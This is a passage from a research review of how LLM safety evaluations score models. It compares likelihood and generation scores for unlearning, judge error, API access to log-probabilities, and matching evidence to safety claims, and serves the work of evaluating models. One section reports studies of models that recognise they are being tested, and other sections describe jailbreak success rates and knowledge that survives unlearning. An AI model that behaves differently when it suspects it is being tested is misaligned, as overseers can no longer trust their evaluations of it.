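BLEU ranked first because of its robustness, although three metrics separated the pools better: probability, the KS test and the JS distance. The last two measure how far a model's results are from those of a reference model that never saw the target facts, so they may have the same built-in advantage as the Unlearning Depth Score. Extraction strength, which ranked first in the first study, wasn't among the 13 metrics, so BLEU wasn't compared with it.

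The robustness formula also favored BLEU. Chen and colleagues calculate *Q* from a forgetting score, which is high when little knowledge remains. Suppose quantization doubles a model's BLEU from 0.05 to 0.10. Dorna and colleagues' formula gives 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If Chen and colleagues' forgetting score is one minus BLEU, it falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and *Q* is 0.95. Calculated this way, any metric with values close to zero will look robust to quantization.

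The relearning results may be high because the generated answers showed little knowledge in the first place. In the paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the model trained on the target profiles had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 on the forget set, and the model that never saw them had 0.207. On a separate test set about the same people, the trained model got 27% of multiple-choice questions right and the other model got 40%. If an unlearned model knows hardly more than the reference model, both will improve at a similar rate and *R* will be close to 1. The average probability of the correct answer differed much more (0.499 for the trained model and 0.254 for the other), so the likelihood score detected training that barely affected what the model wrote.

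Raw probability separated the pools somewhat better than ROUGE did in all three studies (0.82 versus 0.79, 0.816 versus 0.722, and 0.924 versus 0.870). The first two studies used the same kind of pools, so the three together are closer to two independent results.

### Planted knowledge and pretrained knowledge

All the target facts in these pools concern invented people, and the models learned them through fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned knowledge with pretrained knowledge, using real and synthetic faces and real and fictitious landmarks. When they unlearned both kinds with NPO at the same settings, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, but declined much more slowly on the pretrained knowledge. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 comparison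 of invented people and celebrities in Llama-2-7B, also found fine-tuned knowledge easier to disrupt.

Memories from pretraining and fine-tuning may also look different inside a model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize text that Pythia-70M had memorized during pretraining, then applied it to a string planted by fine-tuning. The classifier scored 0.500, which is chance, at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. Pythia-70M has only 70 million parameters, so this result is weak evidence about current models. None of these experiments tested whether the ranking of metrics changes for pretrained knowledge, but they give good reason not to assume it stays the same.

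A better test would plant the facts during pretraining. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, inserting passages, biographies and test questions into the training data a random number of times between 0 and 256. For Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on the smaller corpus showed a statistically significant difference in likelihood after 4 copies, but in verbatim reproduction only after 16. Likelihood was more sensitive to weak memorization, although a passage that a model can't yet reproduce may matter less to a copyright holder.

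Even a likelihood score can miss known exposure when the test format differs from the training format. Wei and colleagues inserted some questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the models with a fill-in-the-blank version. The more often a model had seen a question, the less accurately it answered the fill-in-the-blank version. An evaluator who used only that version could have concluded that the model had never seen the questions.

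### Separating pools and predicting harm

Faithfulness depends only on the order of the models' scores. If every model in the positive pool scored 0.11 and every model in the negative pool scored 0.10, faithfulness would be a perfect 1, but the scores would not show how often a user could obtain a forgotten fact. Models are also assigned to pools by which facts they were trained on, regardless of how well they learned them. A model trained briefly at a low learning rate may have learned very little, so a low score for it could be correct even though the test counts it as an error.

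Unlearned models belong to neither pool, because they saw the facts and then underwent training that may have removed, hidden or garbled them. Nobody knows how much each one retains. A metric that tells the two pools apart could still fail on unlearned models. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes cases where metrics fall almost to zero while the model still gives the sensitive information in other words. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated text related to the forget set and found that, by standard metrics, models had unlearned this text less thoroughly than the forget set itself. This held across three models, three datasets and two unlearning methods.

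None of the three studies checked its metrics against what a person could extract by asking repeatedly, which is what leak@k estimates. Researchers would need to measure leakage on the same unlearned models and see which metric predicts it best. Dangerous knowledge would add another difficulty, because tests on TOFU's invented biographies can't show whether a partly correct answer would help someone cause harm.

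## Which score can support which safety claim

When the two scores disagree, an evaluator can always trust the generated text, always trust the probabilities, or choose between them based on the safety claim. Choosing by claim is the most defensible policy, but the arguments for the other two show what evidence each claim needs.

### The case for generation scoring

A model helps or harms people through the text it writes, whether that text is an answer to a user or a command that operates software. A score that doesn't measure this text directly needs separate evidence that it predicts the text, and that evidence is often missing. For example, the refusal vector that Gao and colleagues tested made the refusing option much more probable but had no measurable effect on written answers.

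Written answers can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. In *Don't Lose Focus*, a Llama 3.1 8B model steered toward seeking power solved 53 of 100 school math problems, compared with 75 without steering. In 11 of its replies, the steered model wrongly wrote that the problem left out necessary information. In one, it wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the problem stated it. A drop in the probability of the correct answer would have shown that something was wrong, but it would not have revealed that the model was wrongly reporting missing information.

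Jailbreak tests usually rely on generation scoring already. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) explains that they usually measure the share of attacks that succeed, judged by the model's final response.

The argument is right about what evaluators should want to know. But a generation score depends on a limited set of prompts, the chosen settings, and a grader that makes mistakes, and any of these can distort a comparison between a modified model and the original.

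### Judge and parsing errors

Suppose a judge model detects a share *s* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies is *r*, the measured rate is

*m* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

With *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02, a true rate of 1% gives a measured rate of 2.9%. If a modification halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%, so a 50% reduction looks like a 15% reduction. An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true one:

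*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This correction fails if the modification changes the judge's error rates, which can easily happen. Llama Guard, for example, marked the one-letter replies of fine-tuned models as unsafe. Human graders therefore need to grade a sample of replies from both the original and the modified model. Gao and colleagues chose their 180 human-graded answers in advance and included every combination of model, behavior and steering strength.

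Rules for extracting answers can cause similar errors even without a judge. For the unlearned Zephyr model that Jang and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 14.3% to 38.7% depending on how one counted malformed answers. Evaluators can make this choice visible by reporting malformed answers separately from right, wrong and refused ones.

### Sampling settings and cost

Outside evaluators can't always choose the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave temperature and top-p out of their requests unless they turn off the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off, so an outsider can't run greedy decoding on it or sample from its unaltered probabilities. The measured rate describes the service as OpenAI runs it, so it suits a claim about users. But if the rate changes later, the evaluator can't tell whether the model or the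 settings changed.

The sampling settings a service imposes may also hide rare failures. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the service used to reject any top-p value other than 0.98. At that value, sampling excludes the least likely tokens, along with any failure that begins with one of them.

Repeating a test exactly is also difficult. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a "seed" setting meant to make repeated requests return the same text, but OpenAI has deprecated the setting and doesn't guarantee that it works.

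Generation scoring also takes more compute. In *Speculative Refinement* (2026), likelihood scoring took a quarter as much compute for diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The difference grows when evaluators sample repeatedly. Sampling 64 answers to each of 1,000 questions produces 64,000 replies for a judge to grade, while full-answer scoring with four options per question takes 4,000 runs and no judge.

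### Models that suspect a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six open-weight models distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each model, they averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction. In each model's best layer, a new prompt's position along this direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

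In an honesty test, a judge model found at least a weak sign that the models were aware of being tested in only 0.2% to 6.1% of their replies. The internal signal barely predicted which replies showed this awareness, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every layer of every model. So an evaluator who discards replies that mention a test can't assume that the model treated the remaining prompts as ordinary use.

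The internal signal may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions are worded differently from ordinary messages. The experiment also doesn't show how much the models' harmful behavior would change if they mistook a test for real use. But evaluators already take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

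Likelihood scoring has the same problem, because the model computes its probabilities from the same activations. A question with four lettered options may look even more like a test than an open request does.

### The case for likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring avoids many of the difficulties of generation scoring. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) classes likelihood scores as deterministic and generation scores as dependent on configuration. Likelihood scores require no judge model and take little compute, so an evaluator can run them after every small change to a model. The evaluator can also use them to detect a shift long before it changes a greedy answer, and to measure the probability of a harmful text too rare to appear in a practical number of samples.

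Scoring only the final replies also discards information. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* tracks the logits at every step of a reply to show when the model moves toward refusal or compliance. Two models that refuse equally often could differ in how close they come to complying, and an evaluator might want to know this before someone modifies them further.

A multiple-choice test can also check results that depend on a judge, as the two-option version of TruthfulQA does in *Don't Lose Focus*. If a steering method does well on both kinds of test, its success is unlikely to come only from the judge's mistakes, but when the tests disagree, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge or the question format is responsible. The model can answer a multiple-choice question by writing the letter of its choice, so avoiding a judge doesn't require likelihood scoring.

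The main weakness of this position is that a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing every time. Letter scoring will give the same result on each run even if the model no longer answers with letters. A sensitive score can also detect changes that aren't specific to harm. Giordani found that fine-tuning on insecure code made both harmful and harmless answers more probable. Likelihood scoring also relies on human judgment, because someone has to choose which texts to score and may miss the wording the model would actually use.

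### Whether outsiders can obtain log-probabilities

As of late November 2026, several leading commercial models didn't provide the log probabilities that likelihood scoring needs. OpenAI's guide tells developers to request them only with reasoning turned off, which is possible for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A score from a model with reasoning turned off may not apply to the same model when it reasons, which is how many people will use it.

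Where OpenAI does return log-probabilities, they cover only the tokens that the model writes and at most 20 alternatives at each position. An outsider can't simply supply a text and obtain its perplexity, or compare the likelihoods of four complete answers. Letter scoring works if all the letters are among the 20 alternatives. If one is missing, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the least likely token on the list. Training a model to refuse could push every letter off the list. The logit measure in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* can't be computed from such lists, because it needs either the full set of logits or the probabilities of particular words.

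Access can also fail without warning. In tests that users posted to the OpenAI forum thread, GPT-5.1 returned five alternative tokens per position, but requests for more than one from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned server errors, though another user later obtained 20 from GPT-5.4.

Google and Anthropic offer less access to log-probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic lets developers reach its models through software written for OpenAI's service, but the Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the service silently ignores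 most unsupported settings, so a request for log-probabilities may not produce an error.

When researchers can't access a model's probabilities, they sometimes ask the model for a judgment instead. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, compares the probabilities of a plausible and an implausible sentence. Because GPT-5's probabilities weren't accessible, the researchers showed it both sentences and asked which was more likely. This replaces a likelihood score with a generation score, so a gap between GPT-5 and the open models could come from the different scoring method as well as from ability. For many closed models, only the developer or someone with special access can provide likelihood scores.

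### The case for choosing by claim

Except in a few special cases, neither score approximates the other, so asking which is more accurate in general makes little sense. Gao and colleagues conclude that the evidence should match the level of control someone claims. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that tests of unlearning should reflect how people will use the model, a principle they call "downstream task awareness".

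When the choice of score depends on the safety claim, developers may choose the claim after seeing the results. For example, if a model fails a test of whether knowledge has been removed, its developers could say they only meant to make the model withhold that knowledge. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down the claim, the tests and the passing scores before they test the model. Matching scores to claims also takes more work than running a single benchmark, but a decision to release a model usually rests on several claims, and no single score covers them all.

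### Claim: the model does X at a given rate

Generation scoring provides direct evidence for a claim about how often a released model gives harmful replies. The prompts should resemble those of real users, and the decoding settings should match those of the released model. If 30 of 1,000 replies are harmful, the rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. That margin accounts for chance variation, but not for judge errors or differences between the test prompts and real use.

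A likelihood score alone can establish how often a model gives an answer only when the answer has a fixed form, such as a single token. Otherwise, it gives at best a lower bound on that rate, and evaluators need both likelihood and generation scores to measure very rare behavior, as in Angell and colleagues' importance sampling.

### Claim: the model no longer has knowledge Y

Either score can refute the claim that a model has lost certain knowledge, but neither can prove it. If the model ranks the right answers well above the wrong ones, or writes them reliably, some of the knowledge remains. If it does neither, it may have lost the knowledge or only the ability to express it in that format. Feng and colleagues make the same point about tests for memorized text, where a positive result is strong evidence that the information is present and a negative one is inconclusive.

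Even a positive result can mislead if the test adds knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's invented authors existed, on questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about the others improved. A model that regains accuracy after similar retraining may therefore be learning patterns in the questions rather than recovering old knowledge. Evaluators can check this by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues also recommend a fixed limit on how much information attackers can add in such tests.

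The strongest available evidence that knowledge has been removed from a model would combine low scores in several formats, little recovery after retraining, and similar results from a model that never had the knowledge. Repeated generation tests can support the weaker claim that the deployed model does not give an answer, even if letter scoring shows that the knowledge is still in the model.

### Claim: the modified model behaves like the original

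Likelihood scoring is useful here because it compares the two models directly. An evaluator can sample replies from the original model and measure how much less probable the modified model finds them. Let *D* be the average drop in the log-probability of a complete reply, which is the KL divergence over whole replies. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behavior differs between the two models by at most

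√(*D* / 2).

A likelihood score can therefore set a limit on how much the model's behavior changes, but the limit is useful only when *D* is tiny. If the average drop is 0.00001 nats per token and replies are 200 tokens long, *D* is 0.002, and no behavior's frequency can change by more than 3.2 percentage points. At 0.005 nats per token, the drop that Kaya measured in one lightly modified model, *D* is 1 and the limit is 71 points. The limit applies only to the kinds of prompts the evaluator tested and to sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded.

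For most modifications, evaluators must therefore test the important behaviors in generated text. A test can find no significant difference and still miss a real change. If both models refuse 90% of 200 harmful requests, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the true refusal rate could have fallen by 5 points. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a change is acceptable and collect enough replies to rule out anything larger. For individual answers, the evaluator should compare how often the modified model disagrees with the original to how often the original disagrees with itself across repeated samples.

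### Claim: the intervention controls Z and not the answer format

Gao and colleagues propose different evidence for four claims about steering. The table puts their recommendations into plainer terms.

| Claim | Recommended evidence |
|---|---|
| Steering moves the target score | A larger change than random vectors of the same length produce, with the original lettering |
| The change comes from a particular part of the answer format | The same vector tested with different letters, symbols and option orders, and at different positions and in different parts of the vector |
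| Steering changes behavior selectively | Tests on closely matched situations that call for different responses |
| Steering controls what the model writes | Open-ended answers, scored separately from the multiple-choice results |

Likelihood scoring is better for separating the behavior from the answer format, because it makes testing many formats practical. Gao and colleagues tested each vector under 108 combinations of lettering, symbols and option order. If a vector favors the answer with the intended meaning in all of them, a preference for a letter can't explain the effect. A claim about what users will see still requires testing open-ended answers.

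The recommendations don't set a minimum effect size or judge accuracy. They could be adapted to fine-tuning and unlearning, where evaluators also need to know whether a change affects the model's behavior or only how it responds to the test's format.

### A report on one unlearned model

Feng and colleagues propose reporting leakage in each answer format in a "cross-format leakage matrix". The example below adds measures of malformed answers, recovery and damage to harmless knowledge. All its numbers are invented.

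Suppose a developer has tried to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model. The developer tests the original and unlearned models on 1,000 biosecurity questions and 1,000 harmless biology questions, sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. A judge model grades the open-ended answers, and an answer counts as correct only after a person confirms it.

| Test | Original | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|
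| Biosecurity, letter scoring | 64% | 27% |
| Biosecurity, median total probability of the four letters | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Biosecurity, written letter: right / wrong / malformed | 63% / 36% / 1% | 9% / 22% / 69% |
| Biosecurity, open-ended: correct in one sample | 41% | 4% |
| Biosecurity, open-ended: correct at least once in 64 samples | 78% | 31% |
| Biosecurity, letter scoring after brief retraining on school math | 64% | 58% |
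| Harmless biology, open-ended: correct | 70% | 52% |
| Harmless biology, open-ended: garbled | 0% | 17% |

The letter score of 27% is weak evidence about what the model knows, even though it is close to the 25% that guessing would give and so suggests successful forgetting. The four letters together have a median probability of only 0.03, and the model fails to write a letter on 69% of the questions.

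Retraining on school math, which teaches no biosecurity, raises the letter score to 58%, more than picking the longest option could explain. This result alone refutes the claim that the knowledge is gone.

The unlearned model also answers fewer harmless biology questions correctly than the original, and 17% of its answers are garbled. Some of the drop in correct biosecurity answers probably comes from the same damage.

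The 31% for 64 samples is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from guessing and the team has no model that never learned the material to compare against. Even so, a user who sampled 64 answers to each question would see a correct one for nearly a third of the questions, though they might not know which answer was correct.

If outsiders could use the model only through a service that returned no log-probabilities, they could fill in only the rows based on written answers. Those rows would show the malformed letters and the damage to harmless biology, but not the recovery after retraining, because retraining requires access to the weights.

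The developer could accurately report that, when asked a single open-ended question, the model now answers correctly 4% of the time instead of 41%, with a margin of error of about 1 point on the 4% figure. That might help justify offering the model through a monitored chat service, but it wouldn't justify publishing the weights on the grounds that the model no longer has the knowledge.
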